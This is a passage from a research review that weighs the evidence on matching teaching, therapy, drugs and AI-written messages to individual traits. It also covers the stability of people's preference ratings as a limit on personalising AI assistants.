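They found one study that arguably met their standard. Sternberg and colleagues (1999) tested 324 gifted high-school students for analytical, creative and practical ability. In a summer psychology course, students whose teaching matched their strongest ability did better on two of three kinds of assessment. However, only 112 students were in the groups that produced this result. The researchers also removed outliers for unspecified reasons and did not report the untransformed scores for each condition.

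Stronger experiments found no benefit from matching. Massa and Mayer (2006) built a computer lesson on electronics with two kinds of help screen, one with extra text and one with diagrams. In three experiments, students did no better when the help matched their preferences. They tried nearly 20 ways of telling visual learners from verbal ones, including measures of ability, and none supported matching. Cook and colleagues (2009) studied 123 medical residents and found that matching the order of problems and explanations to the learner's style did not help either.

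Pashler and colleagues don't dispute that people have preferences. Scores on style questionnaires are fairly stable from one day to another, and in Massa and Mayer's lesson they predicted whether students would choose text or pictures. But matching the teaching to these preferences didn't improve learning. Such a questionnaire might therefore be useful to an assistant that only has to please its users, but not to one that has to teach them.

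Later experiments give matching somewhat more support. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 21 experiments with 1,712 participants, matching improved learning by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from just above zero to nearly 0.6. But only 11 of 42 learning outcomes (26 percent) showed a benefit for both of the styles compared.

Three of the experiments show how an average benefit can hide different patterns. Kassaian (2007) had 66 university students learn new words by hearing or seeing them. Rassaei (2018) gave 62 learners of English spoken or written definitions of unfamiliar words. Chen and Sun (2012) taught 139 fifth-graders about energy with text, video or animation.

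| Experiment and outcome | Benefit of matching for one style | Benefit for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Kassaian, first week | 0.78 (auditory) | 0.80 (visual) |
| Rassaei, first test of producing the words | 2.02 (auditory) | −1.48 (visual) |
| Chen and Sun, energy test | 0.11 (verbal) | 0.08 (visual) |

Kassaian's result is a clear crossover. In Rassaei's experiment, both types learned more from the spoken definitions, so everyone should get those. But the two figures average +0.27, so the experiment counts in favour of matching in the pooled result. Chen and Sun's outcome is one of the 11 counted as crossovers, even though both effects could easily be due to chance.

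Chance alone would produce about 26 percent. If matching made no difference and neither method was better overall, each style's estimate would be equally likely to fall above or below zero, so both would be positive a quarter of the time. Four of the 11 crossovers also came from one study of 139 graduate students, in which the pattern appeared on every measure for a history lesson and on none for an engineering lesson.

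Chance does not account for all of them. In four experiments, learners of both styles benefited by at least 1.96 standard errors on the same outcome, which would almost never happen by chance. The four were small, with 13, 18, 60 and 66 participants, and had little in common. One trained pilots on a flight simulator, and the others taught language learners or university students.

Students' expectations may explain the gains from matched teaching. Moser and Zumbach (2015) gave students a learning-styles test and then told them a false result. The students learned more when the material matched the style they were told they had, but gained nothing when it matched their real scores. Most experiments measured people's styles just before the lesson, which could have created similar expectations.

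Sampling error could not account for 91 percent of the disagreement between the 21 experiments, compared with 25 percent for the Texas programmes. Neither the type of style nor the quality of the study explained it. Only five experiments met the usual standards for educational evidence. Most also left out people whose style was unclear. In one, the researchers chose 42 participants from a pool of 223, whereas a teacher or an assistant would have to work with all of them.

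A still larger review, by Hattie and O'Leary, reached a more negative conclusion. *Do learning styles improve student achievement, and who should we believe?* (TeacherToolkit, 2025) reports that it covered 17 earlier meta-analyses and 105,024 people, and contrasts it with a 2023 Turkish paper that reached the opposite conclusion. According to the abstract in *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (Education Research Report, 2025), studies that tested matching found an average effect of only 0.04. Studies that correlated styles with achievement found an average correlation of 0.24, but they often confused styles with learning strategies. A student who plans and checks their work may do well under any teaching method, so this correlation is not evidence that matching works.

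### Prior knowledge and the expertise reversal effect

Learners' prior knowledge has been a better guide to how to teach them. Snow describes several early examples. Mayer and Greeno (1972) used a computer to teach college students binomial probability through either the formula or the underlying concepts. Students who did well on a pretest of probability and permutations learned more from the concepts, while those who did badly learned more from the formula. Scores on a test of general mathematical ability and college-admission scores in mathematics didn't predict which teaching method worked better for a student. Mayer, Stiehl and Greeno (1975) repeated the experiment with 44 students and found the same pattern, again with specific pretests but not with admission scores.

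Salomon (1974) found a similar reversal when teaching people to notice details in complex paintings. One group watched a film that zoomed in on one detail after another. The film helped people who had been poor at the task but disrupted those who were already good at it, who did better with plain practice. A second study replicated this result but did not replicate an effect on a separate problem-solving task. Snow reports the suggestion that a demonstration interferes with skilled people's own way of working.

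Educational psychologists now call this pattern the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, explains it by the limits of working memory, which can hold only a small amount of information at once. A beginner in algebra has to search for each step of a solution, which uses up capacity that could have gone into learning. A fully worked solution removes that search. Someone who already knows the method doesn't need to search, but still has to read the solution and fit it to what they know, which takes up capacity without teaching them anything. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* suggests that extra support may also hold experts back by reducing their sense of autonomy.

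The newest meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, supports both halves of the effect. It covers 60 studies, 176 effects and almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain. Learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with high support than with low support, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with low support. There is far more evidence for this crossover than for any learning style.

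This still doesn't mean that every assistant should adapt to expertise. Where most users are novices, as in the Copilot conversations that Palta and colleagues analysed, it will be hard to do better than giving everyone a lot of support. Expertise also changes as people learn, so a label that was right in September may be wrong by December.

Matching can even slow that change. In the probability experiments, students taught the formula performed skilfully but gained little general understanding. Mayer and colleagues concluded that it would be better to teach weaker students the knowledge they lacked, if it was specific enough, than to keep giving them the formula. Snow cites an older example from 1949, when Brownell and Moser compared rote and meaningful teaching of arithmetic. Some third-graders seemed unable to benefit from explanations, apparently because of their earlier rote training.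 An assistant that always gave novices a procedure to follow might also slow their progress toward understanding.

### What the more dependable interactions have in common

The interactions that replicated best came from sorting people by how well they could already do something close to the task. Preacher and Sterba note that the aptitude measure in this kind of research is typically the outcome test itself, given before the treatment. A pretest on probability is a good indicator of whether someone can follow an explanation of probability. A preference for pictures is a much weaker indicator, and in Massa and Mayer's study it had almost no relation to measured ability. But measuring ability isn't enough to guarantee an interaction, since Massa and Mayer found none with their ability tests either, and Sternberg and colleagues found only a doubtful one with theirs.

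An explanation that predicts when the effect should reverse also seems to help. If guidance helps by replacing missing knowledge, it should stop helping once the learner has that knowledge, and researchers can test this by teaching it. Mayer, Stiehl and Greeno did this by giving some students practice problems before the lesson. The formula was then better only for students who had not had the practice. Learning-styles theories don't predict when a visual learner should start to prefer words. Von Hippel and Schuetze recommend looking for differences only where the mechanism gives a clear reason to expect them and the sample is large enough. Their example of a success is lithium, which does nothing for about 99 percent of people but helps about two-thirds of those with bipolar disorder, which doctors can diagnose.

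The treatments also have to differ enough for an interaction to appear consistently. Peterson trained the teacher to keep four styles distinct and found a strong interaction, whereas Porteus's teacher let two styles converge over the year and the interaction was inconsistent. An assistant told to be "slightly more technical" with experts may have the same problem as Porteus's teacher, because its treatments differ too little. Von Hippel and Schuetze put the median interaction in psychology at 0.05 standard deviations, so a weak contrast could easily leave an interaction too small to detect. All of these comparisons rest on a handful of cases that differ in several ways at once, so they are more useful for choosing which interactions to test first than for deciding which ones are real.

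Which teaching method suits a learner can also depend on the outcome measured. Peterson asked the students how they felt about the teaching as well as testing them. Able, anxious students said they liked low structure and low participation best, while able, calm students preferred low structure and high participation. Snow notes that both groups had learned least from the teaching they liked most. The differences in attitude were not statistically significant, and Peterson wondered whether students dislike the conditions that make them work harder. If so, a tutor that learned its users' types from their ratings could match students to methods that teach them less.

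## Trials that matched treatments and messages to the person

Researchers who treated alcohol problems shared Cronbach's hope, and by the late 1980s many small trials seemed to support it. In 1989 a US government institute began Project MATCH, a trial that eventually cost about $28 million. The researchers re-tested nearly every matching effect that earlier trials had reported, according to *Is treatment outcome improved if patients match themselves to treatment options?*

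### Project MATCH

The trial enrolled 1,726 people, of whom 952 were outpatients and 774 were "aftercare" clients who had just finished inpatient or day-hospital treatment. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three individual therapies lasting 12 weeks. Cognitive behavioural therapy taught skills for avoiding relapse, and twelve-step facilitation encouraged clients to join Alcoholics Anonymous (AA). Motivational enhancement therapy tried to strengthen the client's own wish to change, without confrontation. It had four sessions, while the other two therapies had 12. The main outcomes were the percentage of days without alcohol and the number of drinks per drinking day.

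The researchers wrote down in advance which clients they expected to do better in which therapy. They expected angry clients to do better in motivational therapy because it was less likely to provoke them. They also expected clients whose friends and family encouraged drinking to do better in twelve-step therapy because AA would give them sober company.

The Project MATCH Research Group (1997), in *Matching alcoholism treatments to client heterogeneity*, tested the predictions it was most confident in, which involved ten client characteristics and 16 comparisons between therapies. During the year after treatment, it found support for its predictions about only one characteristic. Outpatients with few psychological problems did better in twelve-step than in cognitive behavioural therapy. Six months after treatment, those in twelve-step therapy were abstinent on 87 percent of days and those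 in cognitive behavioural therapy on 73 percent, but by the end of the year the figures were 83 and 80 percent. A second report, *Project MATCH secondary a priori hypotheses* (1997), covered 11 more characteristics and 17 comparisons, and two of its predictions held. Angry outpatients did better in motivational than in cognitive behavioural therapy. Among aftercare clients, those highly dependent on alcohol did better in twelve-step therapy and those less dependent did better in cognitive behavioural therapy.

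Three years after treatment, the researchers interviewed 806 of the outpatients again. The effect of psychological problems had gone, the effect of anger was still there, and the predicted effect of friends and family had appeared for the first time. The Project MATCH Research Group (1998), in *Matching Alcoholism Treatments to Client Heterogeneity*, reported these percentages of days without alcohol:

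| Outpatients | Motivational therapy | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Least angry third | 62.4 | 73.2 (the other two therapies combined) |
| Angriest third | 76.4 | 66.3 (the other two therapies combined) |
| Least social support for drinking | 75.9 | 72.1 (twelve-step) |
| Most social support for drinking | 60.6 | 76.9 (twelve-step) |

Both patterns are crossovers, and differences of 10 or 16 percentage points would matter to a client. But matching gains much less when compared with giving everyone the best single therapy. If a clinic gave everyone twelve-step therapy, moving the third of clients with the least social support for drinking into motivational therapy would add 3.8 points for that third. The average gain across all clients would be about 1.3 points, or less than half a day a month. Moving the angriest third from the other two therapies into motivational therapy would add about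 3.4 points on average, or one day a month. This estimate is probably too high, because the share of abstinent days was about 8 points higher for twelve-step clients than for cognitive behavioural clients. If that advantage also held for angry clients, matching on anger would gain only about 2 points over twelve-step therapy for all.

Each of the two interactions explained between 0.7 and 1.3 percent of the variation in drinking. A client's readiness to change explained 3.9 percent of the variation in abstinent days, whichever therapy the client received. Eleven of the 21 characteristics helped predict clients' drinking three years later. A clinic could therefore have made useful forecasts about its clients but still had little idea which therapy to give them.

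Chance could also have produced some of the successes. The researchers corrected for testing several outcomes and comparisons for each characteristic, but not for testing 21 characteristics in two groups of clients. At the 5 percent threshold, that allows for about two false positives in the first year, when three predictions held. The anger result at three years is stronger. Its p-value of 0.0005 would remain significant after correction for all 66 tests (33 comparisons on two outcomes), while the social support result would not. People have also disagreed about how to count the hypotheses. In *Are Alcoholism Treatments Effective?*, Miller (2005), one of the trial's investigators, counted 19, five of them supported, whereas the critics Miller was answering had counted 504.

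### Was it a fair test of matching?

Project MATCH was large for a psychotherapy trial but not for a study of interactions. A comparison of two therapies included about 635 outpatients. If clients fall into two equally common types, a sample that size gives 80 percent power only when one therapy's advantage over the other differs between the types by at least about 0.44 standard deviations. The percentage of days abstinent had a standard deviation of 36 points at three years, so the difference would have to be about 16 points, or about 13 if the analysis used the full range of client scores instead of two types. The trial could easily have missed a crossover in which each half of the clients gained 5 points from the right therapy, because that is a difference of only 10 points.

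Clinicians and researchers raised other objections in *Comments on Project MATCH* (1999), a set of commentaries with a reply from the trial's investigators. Clients had about eight hours of assessment before treatment and five follow-up interviews in the first year. Nick Heather repeated an anecdote about a client who could remember her researcher's name but not her therapist's. This attention may have helped all the clients and hidden differences between the therapies. The investigators replied that if assessment can outweigh the effects of matching, matching probably doesn't add much.

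Colin Drummond pointed out that only 39 percent of the 4,481 people screened entered the trial. The exclusions left a more uniform group, which makes interactions harder to find. Jim Orford suspected that skilled therapists had made the three treatments similar in practice. Session recordings showed that the therapies differed as planned. But clients formed good relationships with their therapists in all three, and those relationships may have mattered more than the techniques.

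John Finney noticed that some of the predictions contradicted each other. One implied that cognitive behavioural therapy would beat motivational therapy on average, and another implied the reverse. It is therefore a little unfair to count every failed prediction against matching. But the investigators also searched the data afterwards for any characteristic, including ones outside their original hypotheses, that predicted who would do better in which therapy, and found none.

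Heather limited the conclusion to the kind of matching the trial tested, in which a system assesses people at intake and assigns them to a therapy by rule. The trial did not test how a good therapist changes approach during a session when a client reacts badly. Similarly, an AI assistant that chooses a style from a stored profile is closer to what Project MATCH tested than one that explains something again because the user is confused.

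A British trial then tested whether the main findings held with less assessment and more typical patients. In *UK Alcohol Treatment Trial*, the UKATT Research Team compared motivational therapy with a therapy that strengthened clients' social networks in 742 people. None of the trial's five matching hypotheses held at three months or at a year. Two of more than 100 tests were significant at the 5 percent level, fewer than chance alone would usually produce, and both effects were the opposite of what was predicted.

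The British researchers thought their trial was about as good at detecting interactions as at detecting an overall difference between therapies. But they measured an interaction as the gap between matched and mismatched clients, which is half the difference between the two types' gains. Their detection threshold of just under 0.25 standard deviations therefore becomes nearly 0.5 on the scale used for novices and experts. The trial also lacked two of the three American therapies, and its follow-up was much shorter than the time the social-support effect took to appear in Project MATCH. The trial's results make large matching effects unlikely in this kind of treatment, but they could not rule out modest ones.

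Some evidence also supports the proposed explanation for the social-support effect. Twelve-step clients went to more AA meetings, people who went to more meetings drank less, and the interaction weakened once the analysis accounted for attendance. The anger effect was statistically stronger, but the investigators could not confirm the mechanism they had proposed for it.

### Do outcomes vary more on the drug?

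Clinicians see some patients with depression recover on an antidepressant while others don't, but patients on placebo also differ in how much they improve. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020) observe in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* that seeing different outcomes on the drug encourages people to assume it works better for some patients than for others. Researchers can check this assumption, without knowing which characteristic matters, by testing whether outcomes vary more on the drug than on placebo.

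Suppose each patient has an improvement they would show on placebo and an extra effect they would get from the drug. Then

variance on drug = variance on placebo + variance of the effect + 2 × covariance of placebo improvement and effect

If the drug adds the same amount to every patient's outcome, outcomes are equally spread out in the drug and placebo groups. If the effect varies and is unrelated to how patients would have done on placebo, outcomes are more spread out in the drug group. Researchers usually report the variability ratio, the standard deviation on the drug divided by the standard deviation on placebo.

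*On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) pooled 169 trials with 58,687 patients to look for a group of patients who benefit a great deal from antidepressants. On average, the drugs beat placebo by about 2 points on a standard depression scale, a small effect. The variability ratio, which compares the spread of outcomes on antidepressants with the spread on placebo, was very close to 1, so there was little sign of such a group.

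The test is rather blunt, though. Imagine that improvement on placebo has a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the drug's effect averages 2 points with a standard deviation of 2. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of patients gain more than 4 points and another 16 percent do worse on the drug than they would have on placebo. Yet the variability ratio is only

√(8² + 2²) / 8 ≈ 1.03

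A slight negative correlation would remove even this difference. If patients who would have recovered anyway get less from the drug, which is quite plausible, the covariance is negative. In this example, a correlation of −0.125 makes the two variances exactly equal. If the effect had a standard deviation of 4 points, it would take a correlation of −0.25. Equal variances therefore count against very large differences in how much patients benefit, unless a negative correlation offsets them, but they don't show that everyone benefits equally.

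In research on antipsychotics, the finding depended on that correlation between the effects of treatment and placebo. According to *Understanding variability*, McCutcheon and colleagues first reported that the response to treatment varied less among patients taking antipsychotics than among those taking placebo. They later reanalysed the same 17,202 patients and found that the response varied more with antipsychotics. Their first analysis had assumed that the correlation was positive, but data from patients and studies suggested that it was negative.

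*Understanding variability* suggests treating a ratio of 1.2 as small. If the drug's effects are uncorrelated with placebo outcomes, a ratio of 1.2 means that the effects have a standard deviation two-thirds as large as that of the placebo outcomes. In the depression example, that standard deviation would be more than 5 points, with an average effect of 2. The drug's effects can therefore vary enough to matter to patients even when the ratio is well below 1.2. Repeating both treatments on the same patients, as Senn recommends, would be a much better test.

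### Prediction models that fail in the next trial

Even if a drug's effects vary widely, a doctor needs to know beforehand who will benefit. Psychiatrists have hoped that machine learning could combine dozens of weak clues into a useful prediction. Chekroud and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tested this in several independent trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Their models predicted patients' outcomes very accurately within the trial they were trained on, but no better than chance in other trials. Training a model on all the trials but one didn't help it predict outcomes in the remaining trial either.

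*Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018), an earlier version of the project, used five trials with 1,511 patients in total and 125 measurements for each patient, including symptom ratings, vital signs and blood tests. The average trial had about 300 patients, or fewer than three for each measurement. With so few patients per measurement, a model can easily learn chance patterns in one data set. It can also learn something that is true of one trial, such as how its clinics recruited patients, but not of others.

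If trials really differ in what predicts recovery, a model built on one trial may be of little use in the others. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, raise the possibility that the models instead used too many predictors for the number of patients, in which case simpler models might transfer better.

Some models have transferred between patient groups. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models trained separately on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 people having a first episode of psychosis. When the researchers applied each group's models to the other group, predicted and actual symptoms after three months correlated at 0.4 to 0.5. The models classified remission with a balanced accuracy of about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.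 In the original samples, eight or nine measurements were enough for predictions well above chance.

Chekroud and colleagues showed that success within one data set can be badly misleading, but they did not prove that prediction is impossible in psychiatry. A developer who trains a model on one group of users and tests it only on more data from that group runs a similar risk.

Even a forecast that transfers can support matching only if it predicts the difference between a patient's outcomes under two treatments. This difference is harder to learn because each patient in an ordinary trial receives only one treatment.

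### A gene that does decide the treatment

Matching has worked very well in some parts of medicine. The HIV drug abacavir causes a dangerous immune reaction in some patients, and the risk is concentrated in people with a gene variant called HLA-B\*57:01. The variant produces a protein that abacavir binds to, which can make the immune system attack the body's own cells. In a trial published in 2008, Mallal and colleagues randomly assigned 1,956 patients to ordinary care or to genetic screening before treatment, and carriers in the screened group were not given abacavir. Skin tests confirmed immune reactions in 2.7 percent of patients given ordinary care and in none of the screened group.

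Only about 6 percent of the patients carried the variant, and roughly half of carriers react. Matching is still worthwhile because a reaction can be fatal and doctors can give carriers another treatment. The test is also very accurate, and its result never changes. An assistant's guess about a user's expertise is less accurate and can change, and a wrong choice usually harms the user much less.

### Messages written for one person

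Language models can write a different message for each person, which has made it cheap to run matching experiments on thousands of people. Much of this work studies political persuasion, because researchers worry that personal data could make automated propaganda more effective. The results conflict, as *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes in a review of the field.

The best-known evidence that matching helps comes from online debates. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 820 people to debate either another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received basic demographic information about the participant. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.7 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. For example, if 30 percent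 of people moved towards a human opponent's view, about 44 percent would move towards GPT-4's. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

Both results compare GPT-4 with human debaters, so neither directly tests whether GPT-4 did better with the personal information than without it. The published p-values allow a rough estimate. If the groups were of similar size and the estimates about equally precise, the p-value for that direct comparison would lie between 0.02 and 0.12. This is some evidence that personalisation had an effect, but much weaker evidence than the headline figure suggests.

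In a 2024 experiment with 8,587 people, Hackenburg and Margetts compared political messages that GPT-4 wrote using up to nine facts about the reader with a well-written generic message. The tailored messages were no more persuasive on average, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such experiments. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published a far larger study in *Science*, in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average, and differences in how developers had trained and instructed the models mattered much more.

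The trials' results probably differ in good part because they used different comparisons. If a model is already persuasive without personalisation, a personalised version can easily outperform a human stranger even without any benefit from personalisation. The experiments that found little benefit compared personalised messages with a strong generic alternative. This is the more relevant test for an AI assistant, because conditioning on user types is only useful if it works better than treating all users the same.

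A less convincing explanation is that personal information helps only when a model can respond to objections, as it could in Salvi and colleagues' live debates but not in Hackenburg and Margetts's single messages. The *Science* study also used conversations and found only a small gain. In a conversation, the generic version can also adapt to what the person says, so the profile may add little. The experiments also differed in their topics, models and the facts they supplied, and any of these could matter.

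Comparing a personalised policy with a generic one is a direct but not very sensitive test. For example, two equally common types of reader might each respond better to a different message, with the two messages equally effective on average. If one message's advantage over the other differs between the types by 0.2 standard deviations, perfect matching raises the overall average by only 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that gain with 80 percent power takes about 12,500 people, four times as many as detecting the difference between the types. The study by Hackenburg and Margetts could therefore have missed a modest crossover of this kind. The *Science* study had far more people and did detect a small benefit.

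*Persuasion with Large Language Models* argues that it is more useful to ask which kind of personalisation helps, and by how much, than whether personalisation can help at all, because a system allowed to vary its message can always fall back on the generic version. This argument holds for an ideal system that knows when to leave the message alone. A real one can guess wrong and do worse than the generic message, as with the identical users who seemed to have different tastes.

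The results also depend on how success is measured. The survey describes political advertisements tailored to readers' personalities, which people rated as slightly more persuasive, but those ratings don't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments on conversations about charitable giving, in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and how empathetic they found it, but did not consistently change whether they donated.

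## Do people give the same judgement twice?

The trials of teaching and therapy measured outcomes such as test scores and days without alcohol. Developers of AI assistants usually measure preferences instead, by asking people which response they like better. Conditioning on those preferences can work only if they are stable. Someone may pick the brief answer on Monday and the detailed one on Thursday, although the question and both answers are the same. An assistant that learned from Monday's choice will be wrong on Thursday, and a richer profile won't help if nothing about the person explains the change.

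Test-retest agreement measures how often a person gives the same judgement when shown the same item again later. Few preference datasets can be used to measure it, because researchers rarely ask anyone to judge the same item twice.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

In the 1960s, Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to be answering at random. They had no opinion but gave an answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. That would explain why people may choose one of two options but rate the other higher.

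Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use these ideas to sort people's judgements of AI responses into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave clearly different scores out of 100 to identical responses to the same prompt.

| Kind of answer | What produces it | One person's scores for the same response | Cases |
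|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the task or the response | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
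| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | 1 |

Each kind needs a different remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task where it confuses people. They would personalise only for genuine preferences.

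Repeating a question won't show whether people interpret it differently, though. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may give the same answer both times, so their disagreement will look like a difference in taste when it is partly a difference in how they read the question.

### What the 44 cases can support

We can't infer from the table's 44 cases that genuine preferences are rare. Ghafouri and colleagues kept only cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, which excluded everyone who gave the same score twice. They acknowledge that the cases therefore can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

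The labels also depend on the researchers' judgement of what a person could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. But the scores may have depended on which other responses the participant saw. *PRISM-X*, a follow-up study by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), explains that participants rated up to four models' responses to each opening prompt. A participant might give the same greeting 100 when the other three replies are clumsy and 50 when one of them is warmer.

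Ghafouri and colleagues started from a larger pool of 683 pairs of ratings, of which 136 (20 percent) differed by 15 points or more. Only 65 of those 136 pairs involved identical prompts and responses. The other 71 aren't evidence of inconsistency, because the prompt or the response was different.

The second dataset, *PluriHarms*, has no repeated items. Each of its 100 participants rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

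However, the first version's average rating was higher, at 80 compared with 65. The first version mentions "ignoring alarms", while the other is about how to maximise power output, so many people may have thought the first was more dangerous. For two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, the averages were the same, and only 5 percent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

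### The 18.6 percent of labels that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts, but their appendix gives smaller numbers. They drew groups of five annotators and compared the majority verdicts with those from the full pool. Across 150 prompts, 17 verdicts (11 percent) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 (7 percent) changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together, these 28 changes are 18.7 percent of 150, so the 18.6 percent figure may combine them, although it could also come from a smaller set of prompts.

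More importantly, "inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis. It describes people whose ratings vary a lot within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to how much they vary across random prompts. But *PluriHarms* deliberately includes both mild and severe requests, so a careful person's ratings should vary within a theme.

Ghafouri and colleagues call half of the annotators inconsistent. That half also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, which the researchers take as a sign that noise biases the verdicts. It could equally mean that the filter removes lenient people, in which case the verdicts flip because of a real difference between annotators, the kind that personalisation is supposed to preserve. Deciding between these explanations would require asking the same people to rate the same prompts again.

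### Ten people, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, asked some participants to repeat their judgements. Participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to memories about them and one without. They could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

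People preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. They kept the same preference 74 percent of the time when it had been strong and 59 percent when it had been slight. This difference is expected, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance. The 24 changes include switches to "about the same" as well as reversals.

This agreement rate limits how well any model can predict people's choices. Suppose a person has a stable preference in every pair, and each judgement matches it with probability p. Suppose also that errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. Two judgements agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

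agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this equal to 0.68 and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.68 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8

Even a model that knew everyone's stable preferences would match only 80 percent of new judgements, because the other 20 percent are random errors.

| Original preference | Same answer on repeat | Ceiling on accuracy | 95 percent range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
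| Strong | 34 of 46 | 85% | 72–91% |
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 71% | 50–85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 80% | 68–87% |

The ranges are calculated as if the comparisons were independent. They should be wider, because the comparisons came from only ten people, who probably differ in how consistent they are. The study's reward model predicted 72.8 percent of strong preferences among people it had not been trained on. That figure could be 12 points below the ceiling or almost at it.

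### How far to trust the ceiling

The calculation assumes that every comparison is equally difficult. If people instead always gave the same answer on 36 percent of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, they would still agree with themselves 68 percent of the time (0.36 + 0.64/2), but the best possible model would be right only 68 percent of the time. With independent errors, an agreement rate of 68 percent therefore puts the ceiling somewhere between 68 and 80 percent, depending on how much difficulty varies between pairs. If people remembered some of their first answers, the true ceiling is lower still.

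Some changes of mind, however, have causes that a model could learn. In the exam study by Li and colleagues, novices seemed to want different answers depending on whether they were short of time. A model conditioned on whether a user is in a hurry, as well as on the type of user, could predict some choices that look like errors in this calculation, and so could exceed 80 percent.

A low ceiling also doesn't mean that the model knows little about the user. If each judgement matches the stable preference 80 percent of the time, a model that identifies the stable preference correctly in 90 percent of cases will score only

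0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking more than once. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three judgements matches the stable preference about 90 percent of the time.

People were more consistent here than the imaginary users with identical tastes, who chose style A with probability 0.6 and so would have agreed with themselves only 52 percent of the time. But repeating the same pair is a fairly easy test. An assistant almost never faces the same choice twice, so a user's preference is useful to it only if it carries over to new questions, and agreement on repeated pairs can't show that it does.

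### People change their minds where they disagree with others

Much better data exist for a moral question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each person completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices recurred throughout. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 86 to 88 percent of the time when opinion was divided. Like the 80 percent in the ceiling calculation, these figures measure how often one answer matches the person's usual one.

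People took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, so the changes don't seem to be due to haste. Their answers were less stable when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

Personalisation can help an assistant only where people disagree with each other, but in those cases each person is also more likely to give a different judgement when asked again.

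Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Models of the same person from two sessions matched on 80 percent of all possible choices, while models of two different people matched on 73 percent. The gap understates how much people differ, because the models used to compare different people were each fitted to all of one person's sessions and so contained less noise. For an artificial participant who always followed one rule, models of different sessions still matched on only 89 percent of choices. Roughly half of the apparent change within a person could therefore come from fitting a model to a single session.

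*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same question with 404 people, found that people changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the scenario. Less stable people were harder to predict. When models were trained on each person's own choices, their error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people who were stable in both.

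Many of the participants who gave steady answers came to rely more on whichever factor mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they believed, or tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues point out that an assistant should follow the first kind of change and perhaps ignore the second, but can't tell them apart from people's choices alone.

Judgements of text vary just as much in how stable they are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, a task closer to measurement than to taste, and every repeated rating was within one point of the first. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled writing from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. When the same items came up again, one annotator kept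 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67.

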